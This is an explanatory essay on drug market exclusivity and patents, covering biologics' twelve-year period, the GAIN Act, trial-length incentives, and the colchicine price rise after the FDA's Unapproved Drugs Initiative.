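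The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, sided with the critics in *Emerging Health Care Issues* (2009). According to the summary of the report in Sethi (2009), *14 Years of Market Exclusivity Unnecessary, says FTC*, a biosimilar would take eight to ten years and $100 million to $200 million to develop, and each original might face as few as three competitors and would keep 70% to 90% of its market. The agency concluded that a 12- to 14-year period was unnecessary because patents and the originators' freedom to set prices were probably incentive enough, according to PharmaTimes' *14 years’ exclusivity for biologics is too long, says US govt*. Noonan (2009) reports that two patent lawyers and a medical professor proposed a five-year period in the *New England Journal of Medicine* later in 2009.

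Congress nevertheless chose twelve years. The Obama administration later proposed reducing the period to seven, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Patents and Regulatory Exclusivities in Pharmaceutical Innovation*, but the law did not change. Four of the first biologics to face biosimilars lost their monopoly between 2012 and 2018, after a median of 21.5 years. For much of that time the law offered no abbreviated route for biosimilars, so these cases give little help in judging whether twelve years was the right choice.

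### A simulation of twelve years for ordinary drugs

After biologics received twelve years of exclusivity, some economists argued that ordinary drugs should have the same. Grabowski and his colleagues proposed this, according to The Pink Sheet's *Exclusivity For Biologics, Drugs Should Be The Same After All, Grabowski Says*. Goldman, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2011) simulated the change in *The Benefits from Giving Makers of Conventional 'Small Molecule' Drugs Longer Exclusivity* and concluded that Americans would benefit. Four of the five authors worked at universities, and the fifth was a consultant at Precision Health Economics.

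Noonan (2011), a patent lawyer, describes a simulation in which extending data exclusivity from five years to twelve raises a drug's lifetime revenue by 5% on average. Each 1% of extra revenue leads to 3% more drug approvals a year, so approvals rise by about 15%. The new drugs help people live longer, which creates more customers, more revenue and still more drugs. In the simulation, the FDA approves 228 more drugs between 2020 and 2060 than it otherwise would, or about six a year.

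Longer exclusivity mostly benefits people other than those who pay for it. Americans aged 55 in 2020 spend more on medicines because generics arrive later, and they gain almost no extra life. Those who turn 55 in 2060 live 1.7 months longer than they otherwise would. Goldman and colleagues valued a year of life at $200,000, which makes 1.7 months worth about $28,000 per person. They also discounted future benefits by 3% a year, which reduces $28,000 in 2060 to about $8,600 in 2020, or less if the calculation allows for the extra months coming at the end of life.

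The estimated number of extra drugs depends heavily on how strongly companies respond to higher revenue. Goldman and colleagues assumed an elasticity of 3, meaning that approvals rise 3% when revenue rises 1%. Earlier estimates vary widely. Kong and Zhao (2025), in *Policy Incentives for Pharmaceutical Innovation*, cite estimates of about 4, 2.75 for vaccines, and only 0.23 for new molecular entities (drugs with a new active ingredient). If the number of extra drugs changes in proportion to the elasticity, an elasticity of 4 would give about 300 extra drugs and one of 0.23 would give about 17. The estimates may differ partly because the studies define new drugs differently.

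The 5% increase in revenue is uncertain too. According to Noonan, originators in the simulation face generic competition within eight years of approval on average. Grabowski and colleagues put the average at about 12 years, and the median in the later count of 264 drugs was 14.4 years. If the simulated monopolies were too short, the simulation overestimated how much revenue a twelve-year minimum would add. Celebrex was on sale for almost 16 years before generics arrived, so the minimum would not have extended its monopoly.

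The extra revenue would also arrive late. At a required return of 11.5%, a dollar earned ten years after approval is worth 34 cents at approval and 11 cents at the start of clinical trials, ten years before approval. A company deciding whether to begin trials will therefore care less about a longer monopoly than about higher sales in the first few years.

Musselwhite and Collingsworth (2011), in *Societal Impact Of Extending Market Exclusivity For Conventional Drugs*, objected that high revenue does not necessarily lead to innovation, since the FDA approved 39% fewer new drugs in 2005–2009 than in 1995–1999 although the industry's revenue stayed high. Supporters of longer exclusivity used a similar decline to argue for it. Higgins and Graham, in an article that Noonan discusses, attributed the decline to the short five-year period and early patent challenges. The decline does not show which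 side is right, because nobody knows how many drugs companies would have developed with less revenue or more protection, and research may have become harder.

The letter's other main criticism is that the simulation does not show how valuable the 228 drugs would be. Some might treat infections that resist current antibiotics, while others might be little better than existing drugs. Musselwhite and Collingsworth also feared that companies would get twelve years of exclusivity for minor changes to old drugs. That is unlikely under the present rules, because a minor change usually gets three years at most. But a new ingredient that works no better than an old one would qualify, because the five-year period does not depend on medical benefit.

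Goldman and colleagues acknowledged they had not modeled changes in science or regulation, or generic makers that respond to a longer wait by running their own trials. They also left out benefits such as less pain and better mental health, which would make new drugs more valuable than the gain in life expectancy suggests. Noonan welcomed the study but called the figure of 228 "inherently suspect" because drug research is so unpredictable.

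### What happened when antibiotics got five more years

The Generating Antibiotic Incentives Now (GAIN) Act of 2012 has since allowed economists to measure the effect of longer exclusivity. The U.S. Code's *Extension of exclusivity period for new qualified infectious disease products* adds five years to the three-, five- or seven-year period that a drug for serious bacterial or fungal infections would otherwise receive. A new antibiotic can therefore have ten years of exclusivity instead of five.

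Kong and Zhao compared antibiotics and antifungals with antivirals and vaccines, which did not qualify. Their data covered almost 5,000 drug candidates from 2005 to 2019. They treated 2011 as the first year of the policy, because Congress had begun to consider it in late 2010 and companies could already expect it.

Patent filings for antibiotics rose by 47% relative to the comparison group. Companies may have been doing more research, or only patenting more of what they had already found. Laboratory and animal studies were about 33% higher by 2019, but showed no significant increase over the whole period. Phase 3 trials rose by 85%, but this was significant only at the 10% level. When Kong and Zhao followed individual drugs, they found that the chance of moving into phase 3 in a given year almost doubled, a statistically stronger result. They found no clear increase in phase 1 trials, phase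 2 trials or drugs reaching the market.

The effect on phase 3 trials was largest for drugs with patents between 10 and 20 years old. This makes it more likely that exclusivity was the cause, because a drug with a new patent gains little from the extra years when its patent will probably last as long anyway. The effect was smaller for drugs with expired patents, even though they depend entirely on exclusivity. Kong and Zhao suggest that a drug that hasn't reached phase 3 after 20 years probably has other problems.

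Kong and Zhao calculated an elasticity of between 2.6 and 3.4 from the phase 3 results, close to the 3 that Goldman and colleagues had assumed. But their estimate is for trials, not approvals as in Goldman's. Many phase 3 trials fail, and some of the new ones probably revived shelved projects or tested old drugs for new infections. Antibiotics are also unusual because doctors hold new ones in reserve and sales are low. The comparison would also include the effect of any other policy that favoured antibiotics over antivirals after 2010, such as new research grants.

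Gupta (2024) found a much weaker response to longer monopolies in general. Imperfections in intellectual property rights substantially delayed generics, with longer delays for more novel drugs, but this increased new drug development only minimally. Companies may have responded less because they cannot count on such delays when deciding whether to start a project, whereas the GAIN Act promised five extra years of exclusivity in advance.

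Neither study measures the effect of the original five-year period. Congress introduced it for all new chemical entities at once, in the same law that lengthened patents and opened the market to generics, so there is no comparable group of drugs without it.

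## Drug patents as indirect protection for trial results

Celebrex still had almost ten years of patent protection left when its data exclusivity expired. For a drug like that, the patent is the main barrier to generics while the company recovers the cost of its trials. But the patent describes only the compound, because the company applies for it before having any clinical data.

A rival can learn from the trial reports that the compound works, but the patent bars it from selling the compound for any purpose, so the knowledge is worth little. The patent owner can charge a price that reflects what the trials showed. If the compound fails its trials, the owner earns nothing from the patent.

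Suppose velotrine, the hypothetical drug with $400 million of trial costs and earnings of $80 million a year, had a patent. If the FDA approves the drug 12 years after the company applied for the patent, the company earns $640 million in the eight years left of the 20-year term. If the trials take four years longer, it earns only $320 million in the remaining four years, which is less than the trials cost. These figures ignore interest and patent extensions, but they show that a company can earn less from the same evidence only because the evidence took longer to produce.

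### One owner for the experiments still to come

Kitch (1977), in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, argued that early patents put one party in charge of developing an invention, as well as rewarding the inventor. If patents were only a reward for finished work, it would make little sense to grant them before anyone knows whether the invention is useful. Kitch compared early patents to mining claims in the nineteenth-century American West. A prospector who found minerals at the surface could claim the ground before anyone knew whether a mine would be profitable, and could then decide who dug there and how. Kitch called an undeveloped technical possibility a prospect.

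American patent law fitted the comparison well. An applicant had to show that an invention worked, but not that it worked reliably or cheaply. In Kitch's list of important inventions, xerography was patentable in 1937 but had no commercial product until 1950. A patent also covered uses the inventor had never thought of, so a drug company could patent a substance on the basis of one possible treatment and then test it for any other. Kitch had criticised that rule in 1973 because it did not fit the idea of patents as rewards, but it makes sense if patents are meant to let one company organise the testing.

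Kitch argued that without a single patent owner, companies may repeat each other's experiments, including the failed ones, because each can investigate a technical idea and abandon it in secret. A patent owner can divide the work among partners and pass on what each of them learns. It can also pay for research whose results nobody could patent, such as clinical trials, because rivals that learn the results still can't sell the product. A patent also makes it safer for a small company to describe its compound to an investor or a larger partner, who might otherwise take it.

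The obvious danger is that a patent owner leaves the invention undeveloped. Mining law required the holder of a claim to do a certain amount of work each year or lose it. Patent law imposes no such duty and relies instead on the limited term and, in many countries, on renewal fees, which are tiny compared with the cost of a trial.

An owner may even have good reason to leave a use untested. Suppose velotrine has eight years of patent left, worth $640 million, and its owner is considering a trial in a second disease. If the trial has a 10% chance of revealing a heart risk that ends all sales, the expected loss is $64 million, plus the cost of the trial. Patients would benefit from knowing about the risk, but the owner would not, and no other company could recover the cost of the trial by selling velotrine. *The Patent Option* (Gervais, 2019) quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg, who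 observed that secrecy gives drug companies "the prospect of suppressing unfavorable information" from trials of new uses.

The government could instead choose the owner by auction. Abramowicz's *The Uneasy Case for Patent Races over Auctions* considers awarding the rights to a whole field to the bidder that commits the most money to research, or to the one that agrees to charge the lowest price. Kitch had dismissed auctions because officials would have to define inventions that nobody had made yet.

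He also opposed compulsory licences, which let anyone use a patent for a set fee. Other companies could then look for improvements on their own and demand a licence when they found one, so the patent owner could no longer coordinate the search. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the payment scheme for Aster and Birch, because the company there copies something that has already succeeded and needs no further development.

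### Trials that use up the patent

A company whose patent is already running has a reason to avoid long experiments. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) looked for this effect in cancer research by matching clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 with the survival rates of eligible patients. A new cancer drug usually has to prolong life to win approval, so trials take longest in patients who would live a long time anyway. A privately sponsored prostate cancer trial published in 2011 took three years in men whose cancer had spread, while another, funded by the National Cancer Institute, took 18 years in men whose cancer had not spread.

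Budish and colleagues counted nearly 12,000 trials that enrolled patients whose cancer had spread (five-year survival of about 10%) and just over 6,000 for localized cancers (about 70%). Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. According to IPWatchdog's *Distorting Innovation* (2015), their study found that a 10% increase in five-year survival goes with an 8.7% reduction in research investment.

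These counts are weak evidence on their own, because there may be fewer scientific leads for treating early cancers. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at blood cancers, where the FDA accepts blood cell counts and similar measures in place of survival. Trials for these cancers need not last longer when patients live longer, and the negative link between survival and research disappears. They also found that longer trials discourage private research significantly more than public research. This difference suggests a distortion, whereas a preference for short trials alone would not, because a government would also prefer quick results. All six cancer prevention products that the FDA had approved relied on either substitute measures or publicly funded trials.

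Budish and colleagues used the blood cancers to estimate what would have happened if other cancer research had faced no such delays. They concluded that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long trials, a loss worth $89 billion at $100,000 per year of life. The estimate is rough because research on other cancers might not have responded to shorter trials in the same way.

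The shortage of long trials could come from the patent clock or from companies that care too little about distant profits. Budish and colleagues show how the clock works by comparing the years in which a company sells without competition with all the years in which its drug is useful, giving less weight to later years. Suppose the company files its 20-year patent when the trial starts and sells the drug as soon as the trial ends. If the trial takes T years, the company has a monopoly for this share of the drug's useful life:

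1 − δ^(20 − T),

where δ is the weight of each year relative to the year before. It is less than 1 because of interest and because a better drug may come along. If δ is 0.95, the share is 58% for a three-year trial and 10% for an 18-year trial. American law adds half a year of patent protection for each year of trials, up to five years, which raises the second figure to 30%.

Twelve years of exclusivity from approval, with no patent, would make the share 46% in both cases. Biologics already have this kind of protection, and Budish and colleagues suggest extending it to all drugs, although their analysis does not show how long it should last. In their model, the best policy would give drugs with longer trials more years of protection after approval, because a drug has to be especially valuable to be worth such a long wait and the cost of its monopoly lies further in the future.

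Changing when protection starts would not make companies more patient. If companies give each successive year 3% less weight than society does, twelve years of exclusivity would be worth 36% of the drug's useful life for a three-year trial and 23% for an 18-year trial. Budish and colleagues could not tell how much of the shortage comes from impatience and how much from patents.

### What companies do when a patent falls

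Some drugs lose a patent while their trials are still running. Anyone can oppose a European patent within nine months of its grant, and three examiners at the European Patent Office may then revoke it. Even without a patent, European law keeps generics off the market for ten years after a drug's approval, if the company applied for approval in November 2005 or later. How much protection the company loses depends on how long development takes. The figures below include a European extension that can add up to five years to a patent, as long as protection ends within 15 years of approval.

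| Years from patent filing to approval | Years of protection with the patent | Years of protection without it | Years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 13 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 15 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Gaessler and Wagner (2019), in *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs*, followed 920 drug candidates with opposed patents. Companies were testing many of them for more than one disease, which gave 2,788 projects in all. Companies probably fight harder to defend the patents on their best drugs, so simply comparing projects that lost a patent with those that kept one would be misleading. The examiner who granted a patent sometimes takes part in the opposition case, which makes the panel less likely to revoke the patent. Gaessler and Wagner argue that the examiner takes part more or less at random, so they based their comparison on that instead.

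Losing one year of expected exclusivity is estimated to lower the likelihood of approval by about 3.5%, relative to an approval rate of 30.5%. Companies that dropped a drug usually did so right after losing the patent, before starting the next phase of trials. The effect was clearest when the company lost the patent early in development, with most of the spending still to come. Large companies, which have other drugs to work on, also reacted more strongly than small ones.

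Losing a year of exclusivity everywhere would probably have a larger effect. The decisions removed protection only in Europe, but Gaessler and Wagner also counted approval in the United States or Japan as a success. Opposed patents also tend to cover more valuable drugs, which companies are less willing to abandon. But losing a patent allows rivals to run their own trials of the same compound. Some companies may have stopped because they expected that competition, not because they would have fewer years of exclusivity.

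Data exclusivity can replace a patent entirely when development is slow. In the table, a drug approved 15 years after its patent was filed keeps all its protection if the patent is lost, and one approved after ten years keeps two-thirds. The study cannot show how companies would behave with no protection, or how many projects they never start because they expect too little of it.

### Drugs and uses without a strong patent

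Some compounds never get a patent because an old publication already described them or because they look like obvious variations on known ones. This can happen even if nobody has run the expensive trials needed to learn whether they help patients. Benjamin Roin, who co-wrote the cancer study, argued in *Unpatentable Drugs and the Standards of Patentability* (2009) that companies drop promising drugs for this reason.

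Data exclusivity may be too short to save a drug like Velotrine if it has no patent. Five years of American exclusivity, plus a year for the FDA to review the generic, would bring in $480 million, more than the $400 million cost. But if investors require a return of 10% a year, those six years of earnings are worth about $348 million on the day of approval, and the company would not run the trials. Twelve years of earnings would be worth about $545 million.

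It is hard to know how many drugs have been lost in this way, because projects that companies never pursue leave few traces. Treatments based on the microbiome, the microbes that live in the body, are a case that points in the other direction. Patents on them are relatively hard to get, and the legal scholar Rachel Sachs, whose work Syed cites, concluded that scholars should perhaps reconsider the belief that patents are irreplaceable in drug research.

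New uses of old drugs are harder to protect than new compounds. Suppose velotrine's patent has expired and generics sell for $100 a course. A company could spend $60 million on trials to test whether velotrine also prevents kidney stones. If it does, 40,000 patients a year would take it for that purpose, and at $1,100 a course the company would earn $40 million a year above production cost, enough to repay the trials in a year and a half.

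For three years, American law bars the FDA from approving generics for kidney stones. But generic velotrine is already on sale for its original use, and doctors may prescribe it for the new one. If the dose is the same, patients and insurers will choose the $100 version. If only one patient in 20 buys from the company that ran the trials, the company earns $2 million a year, or $6 million over the three years. A patent on the new use has the same problem, because its owner cannot easily tell which patients are taking the generic for kidney stones.

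A compound patent solves this problem while it lasts, because it keeps out generics for every use. The owner of velotrine could earn $240 million from kidney stones with six years left on the patent, but only $40 million with one year left, in which case it would not run the trials. Gaessler and Wagner point out that testing an old drug for a new use is often cheaper and less risky than developing a new drug, because the old drug's side effects are already known. Yet the reward depends on how much of the old patent is left, which is unrelated to how useful the trials would be.

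### Syed's proposal to abolish drug patents

Syed thinks these problems arise because patents reward finding a compound rather than learning what it does in patients. Each attempt to find a compound is relatively cheap and will probably fail, so he thinks many independent teams should try, even if they duplicate some work. Secrecy and a head start probably reward the winner about as well as they do in other industries. Trials are less likely to fail but cost far more, so duplicating them is very wasteful. Syed cites a 2021 review of 22 studies of drug development costs, 13 of which did not include the cost of finding the compound.

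Trials therefore need a special reward, and something has to stop several companies from testing the same compound at once. At present the compound patent does both. But the patent office decides whether a compound is new and not obvious, and cannot judge whether future trials will be worth their cost. As Gervais also notes, a breakthrough and a minor variation get the same patent term.

Companies can then obtain further patents on new doses, forms and production methods, a practice that critics call evergreening. Syed reviewed 2,872 drugs approved between 1990 and 2023, leaving out four years without good data. Almost 70% were new versions of existing products, and the FDA did not regard 86% of those as a significant advance. This suggests that many patents reward modest work, but the count does not show how much extra protection each product received. Syed cites estimates that evergreening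 and legal settlements that delay generics together cost $3.5 billion to $6.2 billion a year, around 1% of the $406 billion Americans spent on retail prescription drugs in 2022.

Durvasula and Ouellette's *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* found that the number of patents per drug has risen sharply in the four decades since the Hatch-Waxman Act, while the average time without generic competition has changed little. Much of the harm from additional patents may therefore be wasted legal effort rather than longer monopolies. Gupta's finding that delays to generics bring few new drugs supports Syed's view that society gets little from the additional patents. Both findings are weaker evidence against the first patent on a new compound than against later ones.

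Syed would phase out drug patents and replace them with a revised form of regulatory exclusivity. Protection would depend on the cost, risk and value of the trials. He leaves the exact length and scope of protection to later work.

The length of protection matters a great deal. In a short essay with the same title as their study, Gaessler and Wagner warn that weaker protection for new drugs might slow progress. They accept that other incentives could replace patents, so they do not directly contradict Syed, who wants to replace the protection. But if the United States abolished drug patents and kept its five-year data exclusivity period for ordinary drugs, a drug that now has ten years of patent left at approval would lose half its protection. The study of revoked patents suggests that companies would then abandon some projects.

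Data exclusivity in its present form also starts too late to prevent duplicate trials. Before approval, a small company without a patent could do little to stop a larger one from testing the same compound faster, which might make investors reluctant to pay for trials. Syed agrees that something has to prevent this competition when trials begin. A regulator could reserve each compound for the first company to start testing it, but that would be much like giving the company an early patent. The regulator would also need a rule against leaving the compound untested, like the requirement that holders of mining claims work on them every year.

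Gervais proposes longer data exclusivity for companies that do not apply for a patent, or let their patent lapse, and make their clinical data public within certain limits. Companies could keep strong patents, so the proposal would put fewer existing incentives at risk than Syed's. It would mainly help drugs with weak patents or none, including natural substances. It would do less to limit evergreening, because the companies that gain most from evergreening could keep their patents.

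### Exclusive rights to test a market

Companies also free-ride on evidence about what customers will buy. Kitch discussed a patent on an automatic system for cleaning dairy barns, which the Supreme Court held invalid in 1976 as an obvious use of water and known devices. Kitch thought the court had overlooked the cost of designing a reliable system and persuading the first farmers to install pumps, pipes and sloping floors. If those farmers were satisfied, a competitor could sell the system to others without having to persuade them that it worked.

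Michael Abramowicz and John Duffy turned this into a general argument in *Intellectual Property for Market Experimentation* (2008). The first company to offer a new product or service finds out whether people want it, and competitors learn the answer by watching. If they can copy a success quickly, too few companies may go first. Abramowicz and Duffy argue that a period of exclusivity could encourage earlier entry by rewarding the company that tests the market, even when it has invented no new technology.

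Suppose a company spends $3 million to find out whether a city will support an overnight laundry service. The service earns $100,000 a month, but after six months competitors arrive and eliminate the profit, so the company recovers only $600,000. With three years of exclusivity it would recover $3.6 million, but customers would pay higher prices for an extra two and a half years.

Such a right would be harder to limit to free-riders than data exclusivity is. A drug regulator knows when a generic application relies on the originator's trials, but an official could not easily tell whether a second laundry service had copied the first or had already planned to open. The law would therefore have to keep both kinds of competitor off the market. The right would also give nothing to a company whose service failed, even though the failure might save its competitors $3 million each.

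## Colchicine and exclusivity for testing an old drug

A company that tests an old drug earns little if cheap versions are already on sale, as in the example of velotrine and kidney stones. With colchicine, a treatment for gout, the FDA took the cheap versions off the market. A manufacturer called URL Pharma had run a one-week trial and a few smaller studies, and it raised the price from 9 cents a pill to $4.85. The physicians Aaron Kesselheim and Daniel Solomon criticised the result in *Incentives for Drug Development* (2010). They estimated that the new price could cost insurance programmes up to $50 million a year, according to the review *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*

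### How the cheap versions disappeared

Gout causes flares of severe joint pain. People have treated it with the autumn crocus since the sixth century, and chemists isolated colchicine from the plant in 1820. Oral colchicine was on sale long before American law required proof that a drug was safe (1938) or effective (1962), and manufacturers kept selling it without approval. Doctors prescribed it to treat flares and, as a daily pill, to prevent them. Since the 1970s, daily colchicine has also been the standard treatment for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease that causes attacks of fever and pain.

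In 2006 the FDA began its Unapproved Drugs Initiative, which pressed the makers of such old drugs to get them approved or stop selling them. NEJM Clinician reports that URL Pharma decided to study colchicine in response, intending to sell it under a brand name (Colcrys).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2006 | The FDA announces the initiative |
| 29 July 2009 | It approves Colcrys for familial Mediterranean fever, with seven years of orphan exclusivity |
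| 30 July 2009 | It approves Colcrys for gout flares, with three years of exclusivity |
| 16 October 2009 | It approves Colcrys for preventing gout flares |
| 1 October 2010 | It announces action against unapproved colchicine tablets |
| 30 December 2010 | Enforcement begins against companies that still ship them |
| 30 July 2012 | The three years for gout flares end |
| 2015 | A lower-priced version of Colcrys goes on sale |
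| 29 July 2016 | The orphan exclusivity ends |
| 2029 | The last Colcrys patents expire |

Colcrys got three years of exclusivity for gout instead of the five given for a new ingredient, probably because the FDA had already approved tablets that combine colchicine with probenecid, another gout drug. For familial Mediterranean fever, URL Pharma relied on a review of existing literature, according to *The Law of Unintended Consequences Rears Its Head* (Cohen, 2010). The company therefore got the longest exclusivity for the use on which it had produced the least new evidence.

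Neither exclusivity could by itself have removed the other colchicine products from the market. Both stopped the FDA from approving copies of Colcrys, but the other manufacturers had sold colchicine for decades without approval. URL Pharma sued to have their products removed. In an enforcement notice in October 2010, the FDA then gave most of them about six weeks to stop production and three months to stop shipping. The agency called continued sales "a direct challenge to the drug approval process". A competitor could return by running its own gout trials or wait for the exclusivity to end.

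### What URL Pharma found out

The main trial compared two ways of taking colchicine for a gout flare. Doctors had traditionally told patients to keep taking tablets for hours, until the pain eased or the tablets upset their stomachs. *Colchicine—Phoenix from the ashes*, a German review, reports that the researchers enrolled 575 patients and told them to take their tablets within 12 hours of the first symptoms. The results cover only the roughly 184 patients who had a flare and took the tablets. According to the trade magazine The Rheumatologist, some patients took 4.8 mg over six hours, some took 1.8 mg over one hour, and the rest took a placebo.

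Guglielmo (2013), in *The Colchicine Debacle*, reports that 33% to 38% of patients who took colchicine for a flare, depending on the dose, had at least 50% less pain within 24 hours, compared with 15.5% on placebo. The two doses worked about equally well, but 76.9% of patients on the high dose had nausea, vomiting or diarrhoea, compared with 25.7% on the low dose and 20.3% on placebo.

Doctors already knew that colchicine relieves gout. Guglielmo describes a randomised trial from the 1980s in which pain fell by at least 50% in 41% of joints treated with colchicine and 9% of those treated with placebo, but every patient on colchicine had diarrhoea or vomiting. By 2006 the European League Against Rheumatism recommended low doses. URL Pharma's trial directly compared high and low doses, which is better evidence than expert advice, but it confirmed a shift to low doses that had already begun.

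By June 2007 the FDA knew of 169 deaths associated with oral colchicine, in records going back to 1969. Some patients had died on normal doses while taking other medicines that raise colchicine levels in the body, and the antibiotic clarithromycin was involved in half of the deaths that were not overdoses. The literature already described this danger. URL Pharma measured how much several medicines changed colchicine levels, and the FDA used the measurements to set specific lower doses. Those doses are in the approved label. The FDA warned doctors about the deaths in *Colchicine (marketed as Colcrys) Information* (2009) and referred them to that label.

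Treatment of flares did change. The German review calls the high dose obsolete since the trial, and current dosing tables, such as the one in *Colchicine: the good, the bad, the ugly and how to minimize the risks*, follow the low-dose schedule. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said in a statement carried by Medical News Today that without the agency's review the old treatment would probably have continued, to the detriment of patients. She may be right about American doctors, although the European advice suggests that the old dose was already falling out of use.

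There is less evidence that the warnings about other medicines worked. Kesselheim and colleagues studied insurance claims from patients newly diagnosed with gout or familial Mediterranean fever between 2009 and 2012. Doctors prescribed colchicine with clarithromycin as often after the FDA's action as before. They may have lowered the colchicine dose, as the new label advises, which would have made the combination safer. Harvard Medical School summarised the study as finding that the approval was not worth the effort for patients.

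### Prices, spending and use

Two studies tracked what insurers paid. Ly, Giuriato and Song (2023), in *Changes in Prescription Drug and Health Care Use Over 9 Years*, used claims from people with gout who had employer insurance, covering 2.7 million patient-years from 2007 to 2019. RheumNow's *Colchicine Approval Took a Huge Toll on CMS* (2020) reports the results of a study by Natalie McCormick and colleagues of Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes.

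| What was bought | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One pill, Medicaid (adjusted for inflation and rebates) | $0.24 in 2008 | $4.20 after approval, $4.66 in 2015 |
| One prescription, employer insurance | $11.25 in 2009 | $190.49 in 2011 |
| The patient's share of that prescription | $7.37 in 2009 | $39.49 in 2011 |

Medicaid spent $32.2 million on colchicine in 2017 but would have spent $2.1 million at the old prices, according to Healio's *Colchicine prices remain high despite introduction of generics* (2020). Using national sales records, *The Impact of the FDA's Unapproved Drugs Initiative on Expenditures* (Saffore, Bellfi and colleagues, 2017) found that total spending on the drug rose by 437% between 2010 and 2014 while units sold fell by 20%.

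Manufacturing costs cannot explain the price increase. The Rheumatologist reports that tablets combining colchicine with probenecid, which had their own approval, stayed at about 70 cents throughout.

Patients also took less colchicine. In the employer data, the average fell from 35.0 pills per patient in 2009 to 27.3 in 2011 and 22.6 in 2019. After adjusting for age, health and type of insurance, Ly and colleagues put the average decline at 27%. Use of allopurinol, which prevents flares by lowering uric acid, rose by 32%, and use of steroid tablets rose by 8%. Emergency visits for gout rose by about 40%, or roughly one extra visit a year for every 20 patients.

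These results compare the same population before and after 2010, with no control group. The fall in colchicine use in the first year is convincing because it was sudden and three other drugs that act on the immune system showed no such drop. The rise in emergency visits is harder to interpret because it continued until 2015, and other changes in gout care during those years could have contributed. But if even a quarter of the rise was due to the price, the approval led to more untreated flares as well as safer treatment of others.

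Because patients with familial Mediterranean fever take colchicine every day for life, the sudden loss of familiar brands posed a separate problem for them. *Colchicine brand switching in FMF patients* (Jagger and McGonagle, 2013) describes this loss as a therapeutic crisis and reports that patients responded differently to different brands.

### What the trials cost and what they earned

HCPLive's *Treating Painful Gout Recently Became Much More Expensive* reports that URL Pharma said testing, research and educating doctors justified a price of $5 a pill. The company's spending on the trials is not public, but industry averages give a range. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that all three phases of trials for a new drug cost $117 million, which is almost certainly more than URL Pharma spent on a one-week trial and some interaction studies. At their average cost per phase 3 participant ($89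 million divided by 630), a trial with 185 patients would cost about $26 million.

Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people, spent $258 million on colchicine in 2012, when Colcrys was the only single-ingredient version on sale. Suppose the seller kept 70% of that after rebates and the shares taken by pharmacies and wholesalers. It would have earned:

- $258 million × 0.7 = about $181 million a year from Medicare
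- $181 million × 19/12 = about $286 million between January 2011, when the unapproved versions were gone, and the end of July 2012, when the exclusivity for gout flares ran out

That is 2.4 times the high estimate of the trial costs and 11 times the low one, excluding sales to Medicaid, private insurers and patients who paid for themselves. The calculation assumes that Medicare spent at the same rate in 2011 as in 2012. It also leaves out the cost of making the pills, which had sold for pennies, and of marketing them.

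A high return can be fair if most such projects fail, as most candidate drugs do. But URL Pharma had much less reason to fear failure, because colchicine had already outperformed a placebo in the 1980s. Ullman (2010), in *Depth of NDA Research Questioned*, quotes a rheumatologist, Dr. Fudman, who counted more than 16,000 articles on colchicine, including 254 clinical trials. He did not think that one more trial and a few interaction studies justified a 50-fold price increase.

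The new price also applied to uses well beyond the one the company had tested. Treating a flare with the new dose takes three tablets, which cost $14.55 at the new price and 27 cents at the old one. Many patients would pay an extra $14 to avoid a night of vomiting. But someone who takes two tablets a day to prevent flares would pay $291 a month instead of $5.40, and would learn nothing new from the dose comparison. The price of Colcrys also applied to people with heart disease, for whom later trials found that a small daily dose reduces heart attacks and strokes, by around 30% in one trial described by Works in Progress.

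### Paying for the trial without the price rise

The FDA could have left the unapproved tablets on sale until the exclusivity ended. Prices would have stayed low, but URL Pharma's sales would have too, and no company would have paid for the trial if it expected such low sales. Many patients would also have kept buying tablets whose labels gave the old dose and lacked adequate warnings.

A shorter exclusivity would have had a limited effect on the price, which rose because the FDA decided to remove the old versions and stayed high partly because of patents. Colcrys had the market to itself for only 19 months before the exclusivity for gout flares expired, but the price stayed high long afterwards. RheumNow reports that by 2020 more than six independent generics had FDA approval, but the only generics available were authorised ones, copies sold at prices set by the brand-name companies. It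 blames the patents that run until 2029.

Kesselheim and Solomon thought that the FDA or the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, should have paid for the trials. Even at $117 million, the trials would have cost less than half of what Medicare spent on colchicine in 2012 alone. Governments often struggle to tell which experiments are worth funding, but the FDA had the reports of deaths and the European advice on dosing, so it could have specified the studies in advance. The weakness of the proposal is that nobody had commissioned these trials in the decades when colchicine was cheap and people were dying from it.

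The law could instead have let other manufacturers rely on URL Pharma's results if they helped pay for them, as American pesticide law does. Suppose the payments had to cover $117 million plus 50% for risk and interest, or about $176 million. Medicare's spending in 2012 would have bought about 53 million pills at $4.85 each. Spread over five years of sales at that rate, the payments would add 66 cents a pill, raising the price from 9 cents to about 75 cents. If the payments were based on trial costs of $26 million instead, the price would be about 24 cents.

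Either arrangement would have produced the same evidence for much less money. For colchicine, a public contract looks simpler, because the studies were small and the questions were known. A right to payment would be more useful where the government does not know what to test. In both cases, the FDA would also have had to let the old tablets stay on sale, with corrected labels, until several manufacturers had approval.

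The FDA approved 21 drugs under the initiative between 2008 and 2017, and several others also rose in price, though less sharply than colchicine. In November 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was withdrawing the guidance behind the initiative, as The Rheumatologist reported. Ending such an initiative protects patients from sudden price rises, but it also removes the incentive URL Pharma had to test colchicine.

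## European data protection and the publication of trial reports

In the European Union, a company generally has to wait ten years after a new drug's approval before it can sell a copy, even if the original has no patent. A reform that takes full effect in December 2028 shortens this wait to nine years, but lets the original drug's developer earn up to two more, partly by running more informative trials. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses most new drugs for the EU, also publishes developers' trial reports. Anyone can read them, but rivals cannot use them to win approval while the protection lasts.

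### Eight years, then two

Originators currently get eight years of data exclusivity, followed by two years of market protection. Once the eight years are over, a generic maker may apply for approval, and regulators may then consult the originator's trials and approve the copy (Mondaq, 2026). The generic maker cannot sell it until the end of the tenth year. An originator gets an eleventh year if, during the first eight, it wins approval for another use of the drug that brings a significant clinical benefit over existing treatments.

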